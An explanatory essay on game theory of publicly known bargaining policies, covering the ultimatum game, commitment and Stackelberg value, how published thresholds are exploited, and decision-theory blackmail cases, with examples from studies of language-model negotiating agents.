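# Publicly known bargaining policies: when they win concessions and when they are exploited

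## Bargaining policies, thresholds and two simple bargains

Two parties bargain when both could gain from a deal but must agree on how to divide the gain. A publicly known bargaining policy is a rule for accepting and refusing offers that the other side can read or predict before it makes an offer. Game theorists have studied such rules since the 1950s, at first with unions, governments and house buyers in mind, and the question has come up again now that people use software to bargain for them. A known rule sometimes wins its owner better terms, but sometimes the opponent uses it to work out the worst terms the owner will accept and offers exactly those.

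*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reproduces a negotiation between two language models over an item with a list price of $70. The buyer's agent has a budget of $56, and the item costs the seller $23.24. The buyer's agent opens at $10. The seller's agent refuses and claims that it cannot go below $30, although any price above $23.24 would bring a profit. The buyer's agent tries $25 and plans to try $28 next. Neither agent reveals its real limit, and the haggling settles around prices that don't follow from either one.

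Now suppose the seller can read everything inside the buyer's agent. The instructions for a buyer's agent in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) contain the maximum budget as a dollar figure in plain text, next to an order to reject anything above it. A seller who finds $56 there has little reason to discuss $30. It can name a price just under $56, refuse to move, and make about $32.75 instead of $6.76 if the buyer accepts. The budget is the part of the agent's rule most useful to a seller, but knowing it may not be enough. The same instructions also tell the agent to get the lowest price it can, so a language model might turn down $55 in the hope of something better.

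### The ultimatum game and the posted price

Haggling makes such cases hard to analyse, so theorists usually start from a bargain with one offer and one answer. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise both get nothing. Osborne (2004), in *An introduction to game theory*, calls the sum *c*, has the proposer offer the responder an amount *x* between 0 and *c*, and assumes that each person cares only about the money she receives. Below, the sum is a pie of 10 and offers come in whole units. An offer of 3, if accepted, gives the responder 3 and the proposer 7.

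A posted price works the same way. A seller names a price and a buyer takes it or leaves it. Suppose the good is worth $20 to the seller and $30 to the buyer. A sale at $27 leaves the seller $7 better off and the buyer $3 better off. The gains add up to $10 at any price, so the seller is in effect proposing how to divide a pie of 10, and a price of $27 offers the buyer 3. In general, if the good is worth *v* to the buyer and *k* to the seller, a price *p* offers the buyer *v* − *p* out of a pie of *v* − *k*.

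Unlike the proposer in the ultimatum game, who knows the size of the pie, a seller usually doesn't, because it doesn't know *v*. Alavi and Nozari (2026) point out in *When Agents Shop for You* that a seller with no information about an individual buyer has to set a price for the whole population of buyers, and anyone who would have paid more keeps the difference.

### Policies, thresholds and valuations

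A policy, which game theorists usually call a "strategy", is a rule that fixes what a bargainer does in every situation it may face. For the responder, the situations are the possible offers. With a pie of 10 there are eleven offers, from 0 to 10, and the responder can accept or refuse each, which makes 2¹¹ = 2,048 policies. Most are silly, such as accepting 4 and refusing 6. The sensible ones have a threshold, the worst offer that the policy accepts, and accept everything at least as good. A responder with a threshold of 4 accepts any offer from 4 to 10. A buyer's threshold is the highest price the buyer's policy accepts.

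A party's outside option is what it gets without a deal. In the plain ultimatum game, both outside options are 0. If the responder could reject the offer and collect 3 from somebody else, any threshold below 3 would be a mistake, and only the remaining 7 units would be up for division.

A buyer's valuation is the most it could pay without ending up worse off than with no deal. In the posted-price example that is $30, or an offer of 0 in the terms of the ultimatum game. People easily confuse valuation with threshold, because a buyer with no particular plan will accept any price up to its valuation and the two numbers then coincide. They need not. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who binds himself to pay no more than $16,000. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, builds the same gap into a formula for software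 buyers. The agent estimates the good's value at *m*. Its owner has instructed it beforehand to keep at least a share *s* of that value, so it accepts no price above

*c* = (1 − *s*)*m*.

With *m* = $100 and *s* = 0.2, the cap is $80. The agent will turn down a price of $90, even though it estimates that its owner would gain $10. Xie assumes that the owner can't easily override the instruction once the agent starts work. Without that assumption, the cap would be little more than a statement of what the owner hopes to pay.

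A budget is a third number, and it can differ from both. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded the real belongings of 69 employees, and one buyer's agent announced to the whole market that it had up to $100 for a bike. It then bought a folding bike for $65 from a seller's agent that had opened at $75 and never asked for $100. Anthropic had given every participant the same $100, so the announcement revealed almost nothing about how much this buyer valued a bike.

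### Best replies, equilibrium and backward induction

A best reply is the action that earns a party the most, given what the other party does or will do. If the proposer knows that the responder's threshold is 4, its best reply is to offer 4 and keep 6. Offering 3 would earn it nothing, and offering 5 would give away one more unit than necessary.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, each of which is a best reply to the other. For example, "offer 4" and "accept 4 or more" form one. The proposer can't do better against that threshold, and the responder can't get more than 4 by changing policy while the offer stays at 4. The same reasoning applies to the other whole-number splits of the pie. Every such split is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, so the concept alone can't be used to predict who gets what.

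In the equilibrium at 9, the responder's policy is to refuse 8. The responder loses nothing by this policy because the proposer never offers 8, but it might not refuse 8 if the proposer did offer it. Ozdaglar (2005) notes in *Lecture 14* of an MIT course on game theory that some Nash equilibria rest on threats of this kind, which are not credible.

Backward induction removes them. It starts at the last move and works towards the first:

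1. The responder has an offer in front of it. If the offer is 1, yes brings 1 and no brings 0, so a responder who cares only about money says yes. The same goes for 2, 3 and every larger offer.
2. The proposer can work this out in advance. It knows that 1 will do, so it offers 1 and keeps 9.

An offer of 0 leaves the responder indifferent, and if the responder accepts that too, the proposer keeps all the money. If they divide the money in cents, the smallest positive offer falls to one cent. The same reasoning applies to a posted price. A seller who sets prices in whole dollars and knows that the good is worth $30 to the buyer charges $29.

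The responder does this badly because it can't bind itself. It would benefit if the proposer believed its threshold was 5, and it can say "I refuse anything under 5" before the game starts. But when an offer of 1 arrives, refusing means giving up 1 unit to carry out a threat that has already failed, and the proposer knows this. Real people often refuse small shares, perhaps because they care about more than the money or are used to situations where a reputation for refusing helps them. Neither reason applies to the responder in the model.

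### Knowing an action, a policy or a preference

The proposer in that argument deduced the responder's policy from what the responder wanted, without seeing the policy itself. "The other side knows me" can mean at least three things, with different consequences.

An opponent may know an action, meaning what the bargainer does in one particular case. For example, a proposer who has learned only that the responder accepts an offer of 5 knows that the threshold is 5 or lower, but not its exact value.

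An opponent who has a policy's source code still has to work out what the code does. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before it moves. The researchers gave language models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They asked whether a given program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a partner that always cooperates. The best model answered correctly 88% of the time when the researchers had masked the programs' names, and 84% of the time when they had scrambled nearly every name in the code. These are good scores for 2025 models, but knowing a policy would mean being able to predict its play against every partner, which is much easier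 when the policy is a price cap written as a single number.

An opponent may instead know the preferences behind the policy, such as a buyer's valuation. Alavi and Nozari tested whether a seller could infer these from conversation. A language model shopped for headphones on behalf of a described consumer, such as a consultant who flies a lot, with no dollar figure in its instructions. The researchers had written the descriptions to match valuations from $50 to $500. A second model read the transcripts and guessed the valuation, and on average its guesses rose by $1.00 for every $1 of the intended figure. When the shopping agent instead had a numerical budget and an order to keep it secret, the guesses rose by only 21 cents. Single guesses in the first condition were still off by $48 on average, which is a large error for a shopper with a $50 valuation, and the "true" valuations were the researchers'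 targets, not actual consumers'. Even so, the second model could infer a good deal about what buyers would pay without seeing any rule for accepting prices.

If a bargainer can't bind itself, anyone who knows its preferences can work out its policy by backward induction. A seller who learns that the buyer values the good at $30 can treat $30 as the buyer's threshold. Once the buyer can bind itself, the seller can't infer the policy from the valuation, or the valuation from the policy. A buyer with a fixed cap of $25 might value the good at $26 or at $60.

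### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, also covers whether a responder should accept an offer of 1 from a proposer who predicted that the responder would accept it. Two answers are relevant here.

An agent that follows causal decision theory compares the available acts by what each would cause, and holds fixed everything that the act can't affect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes it as the modern academic standard. Once the proposer has offered 1, nothing the responder does can change the offer, and accepting causes a gain of 1. So a responder that follows the theory accepts, even if it knows that the proposer offered 1 because the proposer foresaw that it would accept. Before the game, the same agent would pay to bind itself to refuse such an offer, since the binding could still affect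 what the proposer offers.

Updateless decision theory is a rule for choosing a policy. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed that an agent treat its choice as the output of its code wherever anyone runs or predicts that code. In the later version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out, the agent considers every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs before it takes any account of the input it has received. It gives each mapping the score

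EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) · *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over possible histories *E*, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent follows *f*, and *U*(*E*) is how much the agent values it. Then it takes the mapping with the highest score and looks up its answer to the actual input. Against a proposer who reads the policy and plays a best reply, "accept 1 or more" scores 1 and "accept 9 or more" scores 9. The updateless responder therefore refuses an offer of 1 even with the offer in front of it. If the proposer can neither read nor predict the policy, the offer doesn't depend on *f*, refusing only loses money, and the updateless responder accepts like anybody else.

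Philosophers disagree about which agent is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend a close relative of the updateless view, largely because agents who follow it end up richer. A critical review, *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends the causal view with a puzzle about two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and a predictor has put $1 million in the other only if it expected the player to leave the $1,000 behind. The review argues that taking both boxes is rational because it always brings $1,000 more than taking one, even though most people who take both leave with $1,000 and nearly all the others leave with $1 million. A bargainer who writes its policy in advance does not have to settle this dispute. Soares and Fallenstein observe that causal decision theory also favours building an agent that refuses blackmail, as long as the agent is built before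 the prediction is made.

In the earlier example, the seller has a cost of $23.24 and can read the code of the buyer's agent. If the code sets a fixed cap of $25, the seller's best reply is to sell at $25 and make $1.76, because holding out would earn it nothing. If the cap is $56, its best reply is to charge $56. Publishing the policy makes the agent a leader, since the seller has to adapt to it, but also lets the seller exploit the agent. What determines which effect is larger?

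## How being known in advance can win concessions

A known policy helps its owner when the other side can see that it must give way or lose the deal, and would rather give way. Schelling made this argument with wage talks, tariff negotiations and house sales in mind. It has five steps:

1. There is a range of deals that both parties prefer to no deal.
2. Inside that range, each party would retreat if the deal depended on it, and each knows this about the other. Merely insisting on a particular point therefore achieves little.
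3. A party makes the final concession when it expects that the other won't.
4. One party makes itself unable to retreat, and the other sees this.
5. The other party can now accept those terms or get nothing. It prefers the deal, so it accepts.

Schelling compares commitment in bargaining to the "last clear chance", a doctrine from accident law. Two drivers heading for a collision may lose the power to prevent it at different moments. If one speeds up until he can't stop, and the other realises it, the other has to yield to avoid a crash. Similarly, a bargainer who commits gives up his own last chance to prevent a breakdown and leaves the decision to the other side, which has a strong reason to prevent it.

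The hard part is becoming unable to retreat. Schelling's house buyer can say that he will stop at $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay up to $20,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, he would now gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. Refusing is then his best reply to any price above $16,000, and the seller can work this out by the same backward induction that hurt the responder in the ultimatum game. The forfeit has to be large enough, because if it were only $3,000, the seller could charge just under $17,000 and the buyer would pay both the price and the forfeit.

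The tactic can fail in several ways. A seller who never hears of the bet won't lower the price, and the buyer will have given up his flexibility for nothing. A seller who does hear of it can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The third party may well agree, since it would get nothing from a sale at $16,000. The seller may also have already committed himself to $19,000, or be angry enough to keep the house out of spite.

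Another problem is that the other side may be unable to afford the concession. In one of Schelling's examples, union officials who think management will offer a wage of $1.60 stir up their members to expect $2. The officials then can't sign for less without losing their positions or control of the members. The tactic works if management can pay $2, but if it can't, the union has committed itself to a strike that neither side wanted. Schelling lists this as a risk of all such commitments, and it matters a great deal for anyone who publishes a threshold.

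### The Stackelberg value

In game theory, the leader commits first, and the follower sees the commitment and responds. Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016) gives the standard example, in which two firms compete by choosing how much to produce. A firm that can commit to its output before its rival chooses may earn much more than if both chose at once.

To define what a leader can earn, write *a*(*x*, *y*) for the leader's payoff and *b*(*x*, *y*) for the follower's when the leader has committed to policy *x* and the follower does *y*. The follower's best replies to *x* are

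BR(*x*) = {*y* : *b*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *b*(*x*, *y*′) for every *y*′}.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defines the leader's Stackelberg value as

*V* = max over *x* of [ max over *y* in BR(*x*) of *a*(*x*, *y*) ].

The leader works out how the follower would react to each of the leader's possible policies, then picks the policy that leads to the best outcome for itself.

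The inner maximum matters only when the follower has more than one best reply. It assumes that the follower picks the one the leader likes best, which can be optimistic. Take the ultimatum game with a pie of 10, offers in whole units, and the responder as leader. Against a threshold of 9, the proposer's only best reply is to offer 9 and keep 1. Against a threshold of 10, the proposer gets 0 whatever it does, so every offer is a best reply. The Stackelberg value is 10, on the assumption that the proposer then offers 10. A cautious responder replaces the inner maximum with a minimum and can secure at most 9, or 9.99 with offers in cents. Without commitment, backward induction gave the same responder one unit or less.

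### Committing to probabilities

A leader can sometimes do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each of its possible actions, instead of a pure strategy, which is a single action taken for certain. Conitzer illustrates the difference with a small game. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
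| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, which gives it 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so each gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower replies Right, and the leader gets 2. Just announcing Down wouldn't work, because the leader would want to switch to Up and get 3, and the follower would expect that.

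Now let the leader commit to playing Up with probability *p*. Left pays the follower *p* on average and Right pays it 1 − *p*, so the follower plays Right as long as *p* is below one half. The leader then earns

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

At *p* = 0.49 the leader's expected payoff is 2.49, and as *p* approaches one half the payoff approaches 2.5, the Stackelberg value. Playing Down is in effect a favour to the follower, and the leader does it just often enough to keep the follower playing Right.

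The follower must know the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the leader tossed a fair coin and showed the result, the follower would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and the leader would average only 1.5.

Garrido-Merchán uses the same game with 1 added to each of the leader's payoffs, and finds that commitment gives the leader 1.5 more than the equilibrium does. The monograph mistakenly adds that a leader restricted to deterministic policies captures none of this gain. Committing to Down for certain captures 1 of the 1.5.

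### When commitment can't hurt

The leader's advantage in this game is an instance of a general result. von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that the leader in a two-player game does at least as well as it would if both players chose at once. The conditions are as follows:

- There are two players, and each has finitely many actions.
- The leader can commit irrevocably to any mixed strategy.
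- The follower sees the chosen probabilities correctly before it acts.
- The follower plays a best reply, and the payoffs are the same as in the game without commitment.

"At least as well" needs some care, since either version of the game may have several equilibria. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, set out the exact statement. Let *l* and *h* be the leader's lowest and highest payoffs in any Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment. With commitment, the payoffs that the leader can get in equilibrium fill an interval from *L* to *H*. The theorem is that

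*l* ≤ *L* and *h* ≤ *H*.

Most games are non-degenerate for the leader, meaning that the follower never has more pure best replies to a leader's strategy than the number of actions that strategy plays with positive probability. In those games *L* and *H* are equal, so the leader gets at least as much as in the Nash equilibrium that is best for it.

The ultimatum game with whole units is degenerate, because a threshold of 10 makes all eleven offers equally good for the proposer. The responder's Nash payoffs range from 0 to 10, but if it commits to a threshold first, it gets between 9 and 10. Commitment removes all the bad outcomes, though a responder that gets 9 is slightly worse off than in the one equilibrium where the proposer gives away everything.

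Conitzer sketches the proof, which uses the fact that a leader can always commit to what it would have played anyway. If the leader commits to its strategy from the Nash equilibrium that is best for it, every action the follower used in that equilibrium is still a best reply. If the follower then picks whichever of these actions suits the leader best, the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff, since that payoff was an average over the same actions. If the follower might pick another, the leader can usually shift its probabilities very slightly to make the reply it wants the only best one, with almost no loss in payoff. A different commitment may give the leader an even higher payoff, as it did in the game above.

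Commitment can also benefit both sides. Leonardos and Melolidakis study the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets a small bonus and the other pays a small penalty, both usually 2. Each player earns more by naming 1 less than the other, so in the only Nash equilibrium both name 2. If one player commits to 100 in advance, the other does best by naming 99, and the player who committed still receives 97. The optimal commitment is a mixed strategy that gives the two players equal payoffs, close to the best they could achieve together.

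### Where the advantage disappears

Commitment can't help in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the leader wins 1 from the follower if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A leader who commits to heads loses every time, and one who commits to heads with probability 0.6 loses 0.2 on average. Committing to equal probabilities earns 0, the same as playing in secret. An optimal mixed commitment neither helps nor hurts in a zero-sum game, which Conitzer points out is the content of the minimax theorem.

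The proposer and the responder both lose if they fail to agree on how to divide a pie, so the game is not zero-sum, even though each extra unit for the responder is one less for the proposer. Schelling's argument depends on this shared loss. Without it, the follower would have no reason to prefer the leader's terms to a breakdown.

Matching pennies also shows why the leader has to be able to randomise. A leader limited to pure strategies would lose 1 by going first, instead of breaking even. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that in games that are non-degenerate for the leader, if the optimal commitment is pure, then it and the follower's reply already form a Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment. So in these games, a leader who wants to do better than in *every* Nash equilibrium must randomise. A published threshold of 9 is a pure commitment, and "offer 9" and "accept 9 or more"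 were already an equilibrium of the ultimatum game. Publishing the threshold just selects the equilibrium the responder likes from many, among which the proposer would have chosen a different one.

Partial commitment can be worse than none. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies a leader that can commit only to a set of actions and remains free to choose within it. If the sets are adjacent ranges, such as "between 0 and 4" and "between 4 and 10", the leader earns between its payoff without commitment and its Stackelberg value. With other kinds of sets, it can earn less than its lowest payoff without commitment. A bargainer whose published rule leaves some discretion may therefore not be able to rely on the theorem, since the other side will also predict how the bargainer uses that discretion.

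Adding a third player also causes problems, and von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more. Two followers react to each other as well as to the leader, so a single commitment can leave them in a game with several equilibria. They may settle on one that is bad for the leader, and a small change in the leader's probabilities won't necessarily move them off it. A seller who publishes a rule to two competing buyers is in this position, as is a government that negotiates with several others at once.

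### Optimal mixed commitments are fragile

Even with two players, a leader who follows the theory exactly may be taking a big risk. In Conitzer's game, the optimum is *p* = 0.5, where Left and Right give the follower the same payoff. The leader gets 2.5 if the follower replies Right, but only 0.5 if it replies Left, which is equally rational.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that this is typical. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best reply to it that gives the leader a lower payoff. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 there is a single optimal commitment, and it is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. The leader's loss from the other reply is rarely trivial. When the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly from −*W* to *W*, the probability that the optimum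 is mixed and the other reply lowers the leader's payoff by no more than Δ is at most proportional to Δ/*W*.

The way to compute the optimum shows why. For each of the follower's actions, the leader finds the best mix among those to which that action is a best reply, then picks the best of these results. Within each group of mixes, the leader's payoff changes at a constant rate as it shifts probability from one action to another. The leader therefore keeps shifting until it either runs out of probability to shift, in which case the commitment may be pure, or reaches the point where the follower is about to switch actions.

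This doesn't contradict the 2010 theorem, because the leader can still get as close to the Stackelberg value as it likes by backing off from the edge. But backing off only slightly gives it little protection. At *p* = 0.49, the follower loses just 0.02 by replying Left, while the leader loses 2. A careless or annoyed follower could easily reply that way. At *p* = 0.4, the leader earns 2.4 instead of 2.49, and the follower loses 0.2 by replying Left. For most purposes that looks like a good trade. Bulinski and colleagues have security patrols in mind. Airports and coast guards use mixed commitments to schedule them, and an attacker who is indifferent between two targets may not choose the one the defender hoped for.

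Their theorem is about games with randomly drawn payoffs, so it doesn't apply directly to the ultimatum game, where a failed deal pays both parties 0 whatever the offer was. But thresholds have a similar weakness. Although a threshold of 9.99 is a pure commitment with a single best reply, the proposer loses only 0.01 units by refusing to meet it, compared with 2 units for a threshold of 8.

### A published threshold is a price

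So far the responder has known exactly how much the proposer stands to lose. Now suppose the proposer has an outside option worth *w*. The responder gets nothing if the deal fails, and knows only that *w* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The pie is still 10, and the players can divide it as finely as they like.

The responder publishes a threshold *t* and can't change it. A proposer who meets the threshold keeps 10 − *t*, so it makes the deal only if 10 − *t* is at least *w*. The chance of that is (10 − *t*)/10, and the responder earns on average

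*t* × (10 − *t*)/10.

| Published threshold | Chance of agreement | Responder's average earnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 9.9 | 1% | 0.1 |

The best threshold is 5, which earns the responder 2.5 units on average. The very tough policy that took almost the whole pie from a proposer with nowhere else to go now earns about 0.1, because nearly every proposer leaves. Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 gets the responder 3 more units per deal, but the two sides then reach a deal only a fifth of the time.

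The responder is like a shopkeeper who must set one price for everybody without knowing what each buyer would pay. A proposer would give up at most 10 − *w* for the responder's agreement. Because the responder sets the same threshold for every proposer, it loses agreements with some and asks too little of others.

If the responder could make its threshold depend on *w*, it would demand just under 10 − *w* from each proposer. Every proposer would accept, and the responder would earn 5 on average, twice as much as before. Not knowing *w* therefore reduces its average earnings by 2.5. Half of this, 1.25, goes to proposers with outside options below 5, who would otherwise have had to give up more than 5. The other 1.25 is lost because proposers with outside options above 5 walk away from deals that would have left both parties better off.

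Even a little information about the proposer's outside option, *w*, helps the responder. If the responder can find out only whether *w* is above or below 5, it should publish a threshold of 5 to proposers below 5, who will always meet it. It should publish 2.5 to the others, half of whom will meet it, for an average of 1.25. The responder then earns an average of 3.125 across both groups, compared with 2.5 without this information. It needs evidence of *w*, though, because every proposer would claim to have a good outside option if asked.

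The general form of this problem is a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the follower has a private type, such as its outside option, and the leader chooses the commitment with the highest average payoff over the possible types. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a leader who doesn't know the types or how common they are can do very badly at learning by trial and error if it sees only what followers do. In the paper's examples, only a tiny region of commitments earns the leader anything, and all the others provoke the same reactions, so the leader gets no hint of where to look. With payoffs stored as 32-bit numbers, the search can take on the order of 2⁶⁴ rounds. If the leader also learns each follower's type after the round, the paper's algorithm brings the leader's average loss per round down towards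 zero.

Those games are worst cases, designed to hide the good commitments. A responder that only has to set one threshold has a much easier task. If it meets many different proposers, it can try thresholds of 4, 5 and 6 in turn and count how often each leads to a deal.

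## How being known in advance can be exploited

The responder who published a threshold of 5 chose it because it would earn the most from proposers who could read it. Few real policies are chosen that way. A buyer's agent has a limit of $56 because that was the budget, and whoever entered the figure probably wasn't thinking about a seller who might see it. The Stackelberg value is the most a policy can earn when the follower knows it and replies in its own best interest, but an arbitrary policy can earn close to nothing under the same conditions.

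### Payoff when known and payoff when hidden

Publishing a bargaining policy helps its owner if the owner earns more against an opponent who has seen the policy than against one who knows only the population of policies it might face. In both cases, the opponent plays a best reply to what it knows. If the owner earns less after publishing because the opponent tailors its offers to the policy, the opponent is exploiting the policy.

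Take the pie of 10 again, with both outside options at 0, and suppose proposers believe that responders' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 5. If a proposer offers a stranger *x*, with *x* no higher than 5, the chance of acceptance is *x*/5 and the proposer earns on average

*x*(10 − *x*)/5.

The proposer's expected payoff rises until the offer *x* reaches 5, where every responder accepts and the proposer keeps 5. A higher offer would only reduce the proposer's share, so responders whose policies are unknown get 5. A proposer who has read a responder's policy offers exactly its acceptance threshold instead.

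| Responder's threshold | Earns when hidden | Earns when known | Effect of publishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | −4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | +7 |

The responder with a threshold of 1 does well when the proposer doesn't know its threshold, because the proposer can't tell it apart from responders who would refuse an offer of 4. The responder with a threshold of 7 turns down the standard offer and gets nothing until a proposer learns what it would accept.

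In general, let *s* be the offer that proposers make to strangers. A responder with a threshold *t* below 10 earns *t* if the threshold is known. If it is hidden, the responder earns *s* when *t* is at most *s*, and 0 otherwise. Publishing the threshold therefore helps exactly when *t* is above *s*, and makes no difference when the two are equal. When *s* is 5, a responder with a threshold just below 5 loses almost nothing by publishing, while one with a threshold just above 5 gains slightly more than 5.

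The same arithmetic applies to a good worth $20 to the seller and $30 to the buyer, where an offer of 5 means a price of $25. A buyer with a cap of $29 pays $25 if the seller doesn't know the cap and $29 if the seller does. A buyer with a cap of $23 buys nothing if the seller doesn't know the cap and pays $23 if the seller does. This second buyer gains from being known only because its cap is below the $30 the good is worth to it. If the good were worth only $23 to that buyer, buying it at $23 would bring no gain.

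When a soft policy is hidden, its payoff depends on how tough the other responders are. If every responder had a threshold of 1, proposers would offer strangers 1, and a responder would gain nothing by hiding its threshold. Suppose instead that some responders with a threshold of 7 join the original population. Offering 7 to everyone earns the proposer 3 for certain, while offering 5 earns it 5 from everyone except the newcomers, who reject the offer. Once the newcomers make up more than 40% of the population, 7 is the better offer, and a hidden responder with a threshold of 1 gets 7.

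Publicity can also raise responders' average earnings while hurting many of them. In the original population, responders average 5 when their policies are hidden and 2.5 when proposers can read every policy. If thresholds are instead spread evenly from 0 to 10, proposers still offer 5 when policies are hidden, but half of the responders refuse, so responders average 2.5. If proposers could read every policy, no deal would fail, and both sides would average 5. Responders with thresholds below 5 would still earn less than the 5 they get when policies are hidden.

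### Who would publish, and what silence reveals

If publishing is voluntary and free, responders with thresholds above 5 publish and the rest stay silent. A proposer who meets a silent responder can infer that its threshold is 5 or lower, which seems bad for that responder. When sellers can prove the quality of their goods, for example, economists' standard argument is that silence unravels. Buyers pay silent sellers a price based on their average quality, so the best sellers disclose. That lowers the average among those still silent, so the next best disclose, and so on.

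Unravelling does not occur in the ultimatum game. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of all responders whose threshold is at most *x*. The offer to strangers, *s*, is the *x* that maximises *F*(*x*)(10 − *x*). When everyone above *s* publishes, the share of silent responders who accept *x* is *F*(*x*)/*F*(*s*). Dividing by a constant doesn't move the maximum, so the best offer to a silent responder is still *s*. The proposer chose *s* expecting responders with higher thresholds to reject it, so learning that a responder isn't one of them gives no reason to change the offer.

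Staying silent hurts a responder more when responders can choose what to publish. Any responder that could bind itself would then publish a high threshold, so a proposer could take silence as a sign that the responder can't. By backward induction, a responder that can't bind itself accepts the smallest positive offer, so the proposer offers only that.

Even with fixed thresholds, the silent responders have reason to worry that the proposer will snoop on their policies. In the central example, the proposer offers them 5 each but their thresholds average 2.5, so it would pay up to 2.5 units to read each responder's policy.

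### Threats aimed at agents who will pay

Someone who can read a policy can use it to decide whether to make a demand at all. Soares and Fallenstein's paper contains two blackmail cases of this kind. In both, a researcher blackmails a software agent that trades on the stock market. The researcher is honest, has the agent's source code, and predicts its behaviour perfectly.

In *Evidential Blackmail*, an agent sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in. The scandal would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the agent would pay if sent a message asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't. In the message, the researcher explains all this but doesn't reveal which case holds.

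The trap works on agents that follow evidential decision theory, which compares acts by the results that the agent should expect on learning that it had chosen them. Given the message, paying goes with no scandal and a loss of $100 million, and refusing goes with a scandal and a loss of $150 million. The agent pays, although paying has no effect on the scandal. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the researcher will therefore send the message whenever there is no scandal, which is nearly always. The expected losses of the two policies are, in millions of dollars:

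- **Pay:** 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2
- **Refuse:** 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

An agent that follows causal decision theory ignores the bad news in the message and refuses. *Counterfactual Blackmail* is designed to exploit that agent. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. Once it is released, only a payment of $100 million within 24 hours stops it. The cautious researcher releases it only if fairly sure that the agent will pay. After the release, the agent will lose $100 million if it pays and at least $150 million if it doesn't, so a causal agent pays. The researcher can foresee this and releases the virus, but would not release it against an agent whose code makes it refuse.

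This threat depends on knowledge of the agent's policy. A blackmailer who couldn't read the code and cared only about average earnings would gain $100 million if the agent paid and lose $150 million if it refused, so the threat would be worth making only if more than 60% of such agents pay. If fewer do, an agent that would pay loses nothing when its policy is hidden, because the blackmailer doesn't threaten it, but loses $100 million when its policy is known. If more do, an agent that would refuse benefits from having its policy known, because a blackmailer who doesn't know it may make the threat and cause the crash.

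A causal agent would make itself unable to pay if it could do so before the researcher obtained its code. In Soares and Fallenstein's third case, *Retro Blackmail*, the researcher already has the original code, but the agent can still modify itself before the researcher decides. The agent reasons that nothing it does now can change what the researcher reads in the old code. If the virus is coming anyway, being unable to pay would only increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. On some versions of its causal model, the agent would even spend $49 million to avoid the modification.

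*On Functional Decision Theory* defends paying as rational once the threat has been made. Its example is a person who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who is certain that nothing similar will happen again. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting who will pay. The case for refusing is that people who refuse rarely get blackmailed, but this person already has been: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The paper accepts that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

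The review's example is less favourable to refusing than the two cases above, because the threatened harm is so much larger than the demand. Suppose a blackmailer predicts correctly with probability *a* and makes a threat whenever it predicts payment. A payer then loses the sum demanded with probability *a*, and a refuser suffers the threatened harm with probability 1 − *a*. With a demand of $100 million and a harm of $150 million, refusing loses less on average as long as *a* is above 60%. With a demand of $1 and a harm of $1 million, *a* would have to be above 99.9999%. Below that, an agent that picks its whole policy in advance would also choose to pay.

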